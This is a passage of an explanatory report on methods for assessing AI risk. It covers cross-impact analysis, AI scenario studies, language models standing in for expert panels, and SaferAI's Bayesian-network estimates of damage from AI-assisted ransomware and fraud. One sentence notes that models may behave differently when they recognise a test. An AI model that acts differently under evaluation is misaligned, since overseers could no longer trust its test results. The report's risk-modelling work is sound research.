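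A consistency check may also discard a future that is merely surprising. The energy example rejects clean energy under lax policy, but solar power became roughly 90% cheaper during the 2010s. Suppose the analysts add a third descriptor, the price of solar power, and decide that a low price scores +3 for clean energy and −3 for coal. They also think that cheap solar makes strict policy seem less necessary, so they score it −2 for strict policy and +2 for lax. The totals for lax policy with clean energy are now:

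- Clean energy: −2 + 3 = +1, against −1 for coal
- Lax policy: −1 + 2 = +1, against −1 for strict policy

The rejected future is now consistent. It had failed only because the analysts left out the price of solar power, and they could not have spotted that omission from the original matrix. Testing different scores for policy and energy source would not necessarily have helped either, because the missing influence came from outside both.

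Kosow reports a related criticism from researchers who study how large systems change, who argue that inconsistencies can be signs of coming change and that slightly inconsistent scenarios deserve more attention. CIB makes these scenarios easy to find because analysts can measure how far each descriptor is from its best state. For example, energy is 6 points from its best state when strict policy is combined with coal, and 4 points when lax policy is combined with clean energy. A team could keep the slightly inconsistent scenarios and ask what additional event would make each one stable.

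Kemp-Benedict would combine CIB with techniques that select scenarios for their variety. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest letting people describe the future they want before checking its consistency. The impact balances then show which conditions hinder that future.

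## Cross-impact analysis applied to the future of AI

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that AI companies borrow cross-impact analysis from older industries. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* is intended for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The paper covers ten techniques from fields such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, and they expected risk managers in those fields to find all ten obvious.

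### What the review proposes

The version they describe is close to Gordon's. Experts estimate how likely each event is "independently" and how likely it would be if each of the others happened. Software then checks the estimates for consistency, maps which events are most strongly related and generates likely scenarios. Finally, analysts change individual estimates to see which events have the most influence.

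The example is about competition, and its events include model releases by other companies, new funding rounds and the founding of new AI companies. A developer could use the finished matrix to test how releasing its own model would change the probability of each of the other events.

The developer would first have to tell its experts what "independently" means, to avoid the double counting in the weather-control example.

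Koessler and Schuett reserve the method for particularly important decisions and warn that collecting and analysing the opinions can take several months. A developer may have finished its next model by then, so it would probably have to keep one matrix and update it for each release. They suggest starting with the company's own experts and existing software, and paying for outside help only if the first attempt proves useful.

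They also warn that random simulation concentrates on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes. An event with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. More runs would easily fix that, but they would not help if the experts had estimated 0.1% when the true probability was 2%.

Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" companies to use cross-impact analysis, but "strongly recommend" the Delphi method. Delphi has a better record, though it is based on limited evidence. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in American mental health care would occur over 30 years.

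### A survey of AI futures

The review cites one application of cross-impact analysis to AI. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the region that leads and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which gives about 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed people from AI companies, universities, risk organisations and online AI alignment forums. They received 79 sets of answers on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact they would have.

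Respondents rated each condition separately and were not asked how one condition would affect another. Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two ratings. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive race towards advanced AI had one of 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53.

If these figures are probabilities, 0.53 is impossible. Two conditions cannot occur together more often than the less likely one occurs, so their joint probability is at most 0.51. It could be as low as 0.06, depending on how the two are related, which the average does not take into account. Averaging also gives 0.36 for the combination of AI that barely improves and a sudden leap to superintelligence, although the survey's definitions make these incompatible. The procedure included a step for removing inconsistent pairs, but the only example the paper gives is a condition paired with itself.

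The ratings also do not add up as probabilities would. Respondents gave 78% to the United States and Europe developing the first high-level AI, 54% to the Asia-Pacific region and 27% to the rest of the world, a total of 159%. Kilian and colleagues had told them to treat the exercise as a ranking and not as a prediction, so the answers may still make sense as a ranking.

An algorithm then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The researchers settled on four groups and developed each into a possible future:

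| Future | What happens | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and AI progresses slowly and spreads widely | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies compete, and power shifts to them from governments | About 2042–2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited systems become powerful by interacting | About 2042–2062 |
| Emergence | A non-Western country makes a sudden leap during an arms race | Before 2042 |

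Based on respondents' ratings, Emergence was the least likely of the four futures and had the greatest impact. But conditions could be grouped into the same future because respondents had scored them similarly, whether or not one would promote the other. Accelerating Change, for example, combines corporate monopolies and geopolitical competition with fairly good safety standards. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of its conditions are "less intuitive" and welcome the unusual combination. A cross-impact matrix would have required someone to judge whether such competition leaves room for good standards.

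Koessler and Schuett classify this study as cross-impact analysis, but the study describes its method as general morphological analysis. In that method, researchers list the possible states of each factor and rule out combinations that contain an incompatible pair. The study therefore contains no judgements of cross-impacts, although it is the best-known attempt to apply cross-impact analysis to AI.

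There seems to be no published cross-impact analysis of a frontier model's release. Companies may have done some privately, since Koessler and Schuett assumed that companies already used some of the ten techniques. Koessler and Schuett also report that OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before launching GPT-4, and that the forecasters predicted a delay would reduce competitive pressure. That prediction covers one important link between a release and its consequences.

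### How two recent sets of scenarios claim coherence

Organisations that write AI scenarios for governments have mostly chosen morphological analysis too. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, starts from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG examined pairs and triplets of answers, discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios. It then revised the scenarios with feedback from 20 experts.

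These judgements were informal, and a single one can remove many futures. CFG, for example, discarded 128 of the 512 combinations because they had the United States and China escalating their AI rivalry without AI having greatly accelerated AI research.

Another exclusion shows how an error can go unnoticed. CFG ruled out futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international safety agreement. It defines a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all others, and a narrow lead as the best American developer being less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese, so the rule, taken literally, also excludes futures in which a Chinese company is far ahead. CFG's explanation of the rule describes a narrow lead as one of *at least* a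 year, the opposite of its own definition, which may be why nobody noticed the error.

CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought the harmful cases were more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is reasonable for emergency planning, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights would need to consider both kinds of future.

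CFG chose the nine questions from a list of 25, partly because they seemed to affect each other as little as possible. This reduces the number of interactions to check. It also removed job losses, which CFG considered too far "downstream" because they depend on how autonomous AI systems become. Someone assessing a release would want to keep that dependence in the analysis.

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) checked interactions more systematically, at least in its first set of scenarios. In 2023 it worked with more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes. It tested each outcome against every other, which cut the 32 possible combinations to 13, and the experts voted for the five of these they found most diverse and informative.

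GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that work with six uncertainties, each on a five-point scale. GO-Science separated job displacement from adoption, which created new pairs to test, and added an optimistic scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities. The report describes the new futures as "internally coherent" and the method as unchanged, but its account of the update mentions only new research, expert workshops and peer review, not a new round of pairwise tests. The claim of coherence appears to rest on expert judgement, much as it did for the climate panel's storylines.

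GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted, and that restricted access, law or culture could keep adoption low. None of the five scenarios describes highly capable AI that few people use. A developer helps to create that situation when it withholds its best model or limits it to a few customers.

A scenario can pass every pairwise test and still be inconsistent under CIB. Suppose that high capability, low prices and public trust each mildly favour wide adoption, but none of them rules out low adoption. A scenario that combines all three with low adoption then passes every pairwise test. In CIB, each of the three might add 1 to the score for wide adoption and subtract 1 from the score for low adoption. The scenario fails because wide adoption scores +3 and low adoption scores −3.

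### Language models as the expert panel

A full matrix requires many more expert judgements than a search for incompatible pairs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, rates specialists in the relevant field as the most valid source of estimates but notes that they are scarce. The participants considered professional forecasters as a partial substitute, and language models playing experts as a possible replacement or supplement.

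*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used a language model for an entire CIB study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, such as the strictness of climate policy and the role of hydrogen. Scoring how each state affects the states of every other descriptor requires 1,890 scores, for which a human group would need 63 hours at two minutes per score.

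For every decision, the model had to write each expert's position and reasons, then a discussion among them. Ross and Ross instructed it to make the experts argumentative and not let them agree too quickly. The model then recorded one agreed result and the reasons for it. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, and a reader who doubts a score can look up the argument behind it. Outsiders could rarely do that in the projects Kosow studied.

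Most of the disagreements are recorded only in the transcripts. Each cell of the matrix has a single agreed score and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The computer then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each score at random from a distribution around the agreed value. The standard deviation was 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, and it grew by half between 2025 and 2050.

Giving each cell a single score and a confidence level represents vague uncertainty better than a real dispute. Suppose two experts think strict policy strongly promotes grid construction (+3), while three think it slightly hinders it (−1). If they settle on +1 with low confidence, most simulations use a value near +1, which none of the experts believed. The simulations also draw each cell separately, so a single run can combine one side's view of policy with the other side's view of public opinion. Running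 a separate matrix for each side would avoid both problems and, with simulated experts, would require very few extra resources.

The panel also had policy and public acceptance change partly at random between periods, with probabilities it chose itself. Ten simulated stakeholders, including an industry representative and an environmentalist, then selected one of four pathways. In that pathway, climate policy becomes strict in 2045 because of a random draw. The stakeholders had instructions to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so their choice is not evidence that Germany will meet that target.

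Ross and Ross did not compare any of this with human judgement, even by asking a human panel to fill in a sample of the same matrix's cells. They cite earlier scenario work on the German energy transition that might have served as a comparison. Their study shows that a model can complete the procedure, and they say it does so in days instead of months. They describe the resulting scenarios as high-quality but offer no test of their quality.

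They do acknowledge that a scenario can pass the CIB test and still make a poor story, and that experts could step in at any stage to correct it. Three weeks later, one of the two, Andrew Ross, went further in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026). He reuses the simulated panel's data and warns against "mistaking elicitation for identification", that is, treating opinions as if they had established a real effect. He adds that the share of simulations ending in a given state is not the probability of that state.

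### Recruiting experts on social media

Another way to save labour is to recruit human experts online. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, tried this for the adoption of renewable energy. They found 36 relevant factors in published research, which would have required 1,260 judgements about pairs. Using the strength of the relationships reported in that research, they reduced the list to seven factors, each of which could be high or low. They then posted their survey on X. Within two weeks, 31 people had met their criteria for expertise, but only 14 finished the survey.

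Thompson and colleagues took the median answer for each cell and found two consistent scenarios, one with all seven factors high and one with all seven low. They found a third, mixed scenario only when they loosened the consistency rule.

The two extremes result from the factors the researchers chose. Awareness, ease of use, good value and the other factors all promote one another, so if all are high or all are low, they keep one another that way. To get a less predictable result, the researchers would have needed factors that inhibit others, such as local opposition to wind farms. They accept that the result may be predictable and present it as a demonstration of the method. They did not compare it with the results of a conventional panel.

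Their shortcut would also be hard to apply to a new AI model because it depends on a large body of published research about how the factors are related. Thompson and colleagues expect difficulties in emerging fields.

### Are simulated experts independent?

The 14 people who answered the survey on X did so separately. They may have read the same articles, but each could make different mistakes, and taking the median cancels some of those out. Five experts played by one model all draw on the same training data. In Ross and Ross's procedure, they also share a discussion, so the model can take one expert's position into account when it writes the next expert's.

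The cost of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. If each of n experts has an error with standard deviation s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the error of their average has a standard deviation of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If experts are typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the average of five is typically off by 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.2 points, hardly better than one expert. Averaging a thousand such experts would only reduce the error to 8.9 points.

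Nobody has published the correlation for a simulated cross-impact panel, but a study of a simpler task offers a hint. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated and human panels' estimates of how AI would help cyberattackers. One model's panel differed from a human panel by 5 percentage points on average, less than the difference between two human panels. But on one task, the simulated panels gave 51–61% and the humans 30–39%. The models may have been right, since the human experts had noted that the task was easier than its record suggested. If the models were wrong, though, using several of them would not have revealed the mistake, because their panels agreed with each other.

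Confidence ratings make shared errors a bigger problem in Ross and Ross's method. If all five simulated experts share a misconception, they will probably agree on a score and rate their confidence highly. The computer will then vary that score very little, and the error will appear in nearly all of the 10,000 simulations.

Human panels have this problem too, because their members go to the same conferences and defer to the same senior colleagues. A team could measure how much worse it is for a simulated panel by having separate sessions and human specialists independently score the same 100 cells. If the simulated experts all differ from the specialists in the same cells and in the same direction, adding more simulated experts won't help.

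Germany's energy transition is also a relatively easy subject for a language model, because researchers have written about it for decades. Much less has been written about the effects of an AI model that nobody has used yet. A developer might do better to let a simulated panel draft the matrix and to focus its human experts on the few dozen scores that determine which scenarios are consistent.

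## A probabilistic causal network for AI-assisted cyberattacks

Ross and Ross's simulated panel produced consistent pathways for Germany but no probabilities for them. A developer whose new model can help hackers needs such probabilities to choose its precautions. In December 2025, the AI risk management organisation SaferAI published two linked papers that use Bayesian networks to estimate how much damage such help could do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

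### How the tables combine

The causal network in this invented example has three factors. A means that an attacker uses a capable AI model, B that the attacker gets into a company's computer network, and C that the attacker takes control of that computer network. Arrows run from A to B, from A to C, and from B to C.

| Factor | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.4 |
| B | with AI | 0.5 |
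| B | without AI | 0.2 |
| C | with AI, after getting in | 0.6 |
| C | without AI, after getting in | 0.4 |
| C | without getting in | 0 |

To find the probability of any combination, the software multiplies one entry from each factor's table:

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

For n factors, the rule is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ given the factors that point to xᵢ)

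The probability that an attacker doesn't use AI and takes control is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.048, so the total probability of C is 0.168. The software can also calculate the probability of a cause from its effect. If a company finds that somebody has taken control of its network, the probability that the attacker used AI is 0.12 / 0.168, or 71%, up from 40% before the discovery.

These entries cannot contradict one another. Because the graph has no loops, analysts can order the factors so that each comes after those that point to it. The probability of each factor, given those before it, can then be any number from 0 to 1 regardless of the other entries, and the probabilities of all the combinations always add up to 1. The team assessing the job-application assistant produced inconsistent estimates because it estimated P(B) separately. In a network, it would have entered P(A), P(B given A) and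 P(B given not A), and the software would have calculated P(B).

The guarantee covers only the tables, not an expert's other beliefs. Someone who filled in the table above might also think that only 40% of successful intruders use AI, which contradicts her entries, but nobody will notice unless they ask her. The graph is also a judgement, since leaving out an arrow means claiming that one factor has no direct influence on another.

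Missing arrows also make large networks manageable. Twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations, but if no factor has more than three others pointing to it, the tables need at most 160 probabilities. A single factor with ten arrows pointing to it would need 1,024.

### Nine scenarios and a world without AI

Murray and colleagues classified attacks by attacker, target and method. They grouped attackers using the RAND Corporation's five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. The categories can be combined in about 560 ways. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the team favoured attacks that were common in the past and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine that remained include invoice fraud by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies,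 sabotage of power networks and espionage by states. Because the team selected attacks partly for how much they expected AI to help, the nine are not a representative sample of all cyberattacks.

For each scenario, the team first estimated the yearly damage if attackers got no useful help from AI. The estimate is the product of four risk factors: the number of attacking groups, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the figures were

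10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself the product of nine estimated chances of success, most of them between 50% and 90%. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has 14 categories of objective, such as gaining access or moving through a network. Murray and colleagues included the nine where failure would end the attack in this scenario, so the attacker has to succeed at all of them.

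Much of the evidence came from security companies' surveys and government reports. Attackers publish little, and victims often don't disclose attacks. As a check, Murray and colleagues scaled their ransom estimate up to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This agreement supports the product of the factors more than the individual factors, because 20 groups with 100 attacks each would have given the same total.

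An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and ordinary errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Benchmark scores as indicators

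The team then estimated how the risk factors change when attackers have AI. Nobody had measured this directly, so the team used scores on two benchmarks as indicators, chosen from more than 20. One requirement was that current models could not already solve nearly all the tasks. Cybench has about 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

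Each risk factor depends on one of the two benchmarks, but some are only loosely related to the benchmark they depend on. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, although several scenarios rely on deception. The team linked the size of ransoms to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but conceded that ransoms are probably not closely related to either benchmark.

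The team also used a rough approximation to turn a score into a setting for the network. The best BountyBench result that the team knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had found five of 47 flaws. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's difficulty ranking, which a language model had largely produced. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve those 14. The agent had actually solved two of them, plus three that this setting treats as beyond its ability.

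### Nine experts and five personas

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting numerical judgements from specialists when data are missing. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated the value of each factor, assuming an AI model that can solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters and answered again.

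Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. SaferAI's later post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimates that one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. The experts therefore covered only ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

For all nine scenarios, the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, play five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated specialists gave only one round of estimates because a second round had not noticeably improved them.

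The computer turned each expert's answers into probability distributions. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Each run therefore used only one expert's views, unlike the runs in Ross and Ross's simulations. The ransomware scenario's results come from 100,000 runs.

### How much the damage increased

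The AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts predicted that AI would help attackers research their victims and write convincing emails. Expected damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI that solves both benchmarks.

The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller companies. Each cell shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range.

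| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15.1%) | 4.4% (1.3–17.6%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |
| Total damage per year | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The 6.4% baseline is the product of best guesses, while the most likely chance of success, 1.6%, is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is higher. The two figures are not comparable, so Murray and colleagues compare averages.

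For the AI of late 2025, the top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the estimates are much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall is partly a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of groups, the team calculated the average as

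(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline's most likely number of groups is 10, with a range from 5 to 45 and an average of 15. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a range of only 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, so the number of groups appears to fall even though the expert's best guess rose. Murray and colleagues found that the model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

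### Which factors drove the increase

To divide the increase among the four factors, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Because the factors are multiplied, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. If AI multiplied the number of groups by 1.5 and doubled the chance of success, damage would triple. The number of groups would account for log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the chance of success would account for the other 63%.

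No factor was the largest contributor in every scenario. The number of attacks per group was never the largest, since the simulated experts thought that more attacks would raise the risk of getting caught. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

In the scenario that human experts assessed, the hardest stages for attackers changed as AI improved. Without AI, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network, but with the AI of late 2025 it was a smaller one. A defender who bases spending on last year's obstacles could therefore protect the wrong stage, although the experts' estimates are the only evidence for this change.

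### Where human and simulated experts differed

The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the increase in total damage that human experts expected was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

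All the comparisons between the nine scenarios use the simulated estimates, so they may understate the risk. Alternatively, the human experts may have overestimated it. The team has no measured outcome to check either set of estimates against.

The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement was greater for more capable AI. In the workshop, some argued that the main obstacle to starting a ransomware business is not technical, because established gangs want partners with money and a reputation. If they are right, better AI would add few new groups. Others expected newcomers to work without the gangs. Settling this dispute would still leave a wide range of estimates for total damage, because no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty.

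An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average should arguably be less certain and give wider ranges. For some experts, the correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.8, but for one it was only 0.08. The human experts became less certain as they considered more capable AI, but the simulated experts showed no clear trend.

The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. A Bayesian network allows such answers because each level of AI has its own row in the table, and any probability can be entered there. The network guarantees that the probabilities are arithmetically consistent, but not that they make sense as a description of AI.

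### When models outgrow the benchmarks

The simulations date from October 2025, about six months before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked a jump in cyber capability. The estimates for "current" AI are therefore out of date, and those for the hypothetical AI that solves both benchmarks may better reflect what attackers could now use.

The network also gives the same estimate for every model that solves all the tasks, even if one is ten times as capable as another. The experts estimated the risk from an AI that could solve the hardest task on the list and little beyond it. If risk rises with capability, their estimate is only a lower limit for stronger models.

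The team's rule is that a benchmark should no longer serve as an indicator once models have nearly solved it. Replacing it means asking the experts all the questions again for the new tasks. A large developer could easily afford the $10,000 per scenario, but the process takes eight weeks, which is a long time to delay a release.

Commenting on SaferAI's post, a critic named Fabien wrote that he did not find Mythos Preview's benchmark scores very informative about its potential impact. SaferAI replied that its reliance on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation and that it was adding other evidence, such as incident reports and tests on simulated company networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that companies may tune models to score well.

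### What a network adds to a matrix

A network can include the three-way effects that a cross-impact matrix leaves out. In the nuclear waste store example, if arrows ran from the canister and the clay to the rock, the rock's table would have a row for the case where both the canister and the clay have failed, so the experts would have to consider it. Analysts can also enter new evidence about one factor and use the network to update the others. But they have to decide the direction of every arrow before anyone estimates any probabilities.

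SaferAI's networks use only part of this. The chance of success is mostly calculated from a chain of stages, where each stage's probability depends on success at the stage before. The four main factors are then multiplied together, so a spreadsheet could do much of the calculation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely success at one stage is given success at another.

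The multiplication also treats the four factors as unrelated once the AI's capability is known. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 10 groups and a 5% chance of success, and one with 30 groups and a 15% chance, because easy profits attract criminals. If each group attacks once, the expected number of successes is

(10 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.15) / 2 = 2.5

Multiplying the average of 20 groups by the average of 10% gives only 2. The team could add an arrow from success to the number of groups, but the experts would then have to estimate how strongly criminals respond to profits.

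Fabien mainly objected that experts would do better if they estimated the yearly damage directly, because they could then allow for such effects in their heads. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and are more likely to have the same scenario in mind when answering them. It cited a textbook that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of breaking estimates up, but it had not compared the two approaches for cyberattacks. Fabien replied that if experts agree on the narrow questions but still disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, and multiplying the estimates hides this. SaferAI wants to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones. That comparison would be more useful than another nine scenarios, because it could show whether the structure improves the estimates or just makes them easier to inspect.

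### Attackers and defenders who adapt

When attacks succeed more often, companies spend more on security, which makes attacks succeed less often. A Bayesian network cannot contain this loop. SaferAI's models keep defences constant, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

The same AI could leave the number of successful ransomware attacks unchanged or quadruple it, depending on how companies and attackers respond. At baseline, 2,000 attacks a year with a 6.4% chance of success give 128 successes. If AI doubles the chance of success and nobody reacts, there are 256. If companies improve their security until the chance is back to 6.4%, there are 128 again. If companies do nothing and the profits lead attackers to double the number of attacks, there are 512.

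*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks, to set risk limits that would trigger a response such as pausing a release. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, that design includes defences as factors. This lets analysts compare well-defended and badly defended companies, but not follow how one turns into the other. Following that change would require splitting the network into time steps and estimating how fast attackers and defenders react, and those estimates are probably harder to get than anything the nine experts supplied. It makes sense to draw the loop between attackers and defenders on a causal map first, to see which reactions the network will leave out.

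### Does a benchmark score say anything about causes?

In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark score to the risk factors. These arrows would be wrong if read as causal. If a developer trained a model on the answers to Cybench, its score would rise, but criminals would be no more dangerous. The model's underlying ability, which also affects the score, is what might help them. The arrows are still useful for prediction as long as scores and ability rise together.

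Testing the causal claim would require an experiment in which some people attempt realistic attacks with AI and others attempt them without it. Such studies are expensive, and researchers are unlikely to be able to recruit a state's best hackers. Even a good experiment would measure only how the AI available at the time affects an attack's chance of success, not how many criminals take up ransomware.

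Analysts could also test the models against real incidents. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, analysts should review the model. Smaller effects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In the surveys behind their baseline, the average ransom rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another, and no one attributed either change to AI. Records of attacks also rarely state whether AI was involved, and as more criminals use it, there will be fewer attacks without AI for comparison. When it published its post, SaferAI had not yet checked its models against incident data.

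The risk models compare a world in which attackers get no help from AI with one in which all of them have full access to it. A developer deciding whether to release a new AI model needs to know how much risk it would add beyond that of the AI attackers already have. The developer could subtract the network's estimate for existing AI models from its estimate for the new one, but would also have to judge how many attackers would get past the new model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because determined users could still get past the safeguards of leading models. The network would therefore give the same damage estimate for a public release as for one limited to vetted security companies.

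The developer also can't add up the nine scenarios to get the total effect on cybercrime, because none of them covers self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* builds a separate model for these. Rare attacks of that size could account for much of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates such extremes, because they ask experts about averages.

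### Trust, politics and other diffuse effects

Murray and colleagues designed the method for risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through a series of effects over time, such as labour market disruption.

This is because the formula requires attempts that analysts can count, a point at which each one succeeds or fails, and a unit of harm. Fraud with cloned voices fits because police can count the cases and add up the losses. A general loss of trust in phone calls doesn't fit because it has no attackers and no moment of success. People who trust calls less may also be harder to defraud, which creates another loop.

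An analyst could still draw a network with factors such as trust in news, rated "high" or "low", and ask experts to fill in the probability tables. Like any Bayesian network, it would be free of contradictions. But unless the experts agreed on what counts as low trust, such as a particular answer in a yearly survey, their probabilities would refer to different things, and no later observation could prove them wrong.

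SaferAI has become more cautious about using the method, even within its intended range. It is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it told Fabien that it was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

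## Correlation and cause in the case of chatbots and call-centre jobs

SaferAI's method doesn't cover job losses, but employment statistics show call-centre work shrinking while companies adopt chatbots. Before drawing an arrow from chatbots to job losses, an assessor has to judge whether one caused the other or they merely coincided.

According to Revelio Labs' October 2026 analysis, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the number of people working in call centres worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline started in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots.

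By contrast, contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The economist JC Punongbayan cites these figures, from the country's industry association, in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Both figures can be right, because they cover different periods, the Philippine one includes back-office work, and one country can add jobs while the world total falls. Neither figure shows how AI affected jobs. As Punongbayan points out, Philippine firms might have hired even more people without it.

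### Rival explanations

Several things could have reduced call-centre employment since 2023, and each should leave other traces.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Chatbots answer calls that people used to answer | Firms that get a chatbot early hire fewer call-centre staff than similar firms that get one later |
| Firms are cutting costs for other reasons | The same firms also cut jobs that chatbots cannot do, and start before they adopt one |
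| Firms hired too many people during the pandemic | The call centres that grew fastest then shrink most, with or without chatbots |
| Firms are moving the work abroad | Jobs lost in rich countries reappear at the same companies' suppliers elsewhere |
| Customers use websites and apps instead | Calls also fall at firms without a chatbot |
| The data are misleading | Payroll or tax records show no similar fall |

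Revelio Labs offers some evidence against a general downturn as the cause. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing. The comparison cannot rule out causes specific to call centres, such as a shift to self-service websites.

Revelio relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles. Its coverage is best for large firms and technical workers in North America and Europe, so it is probably weaker for call-centre workers in Manila.

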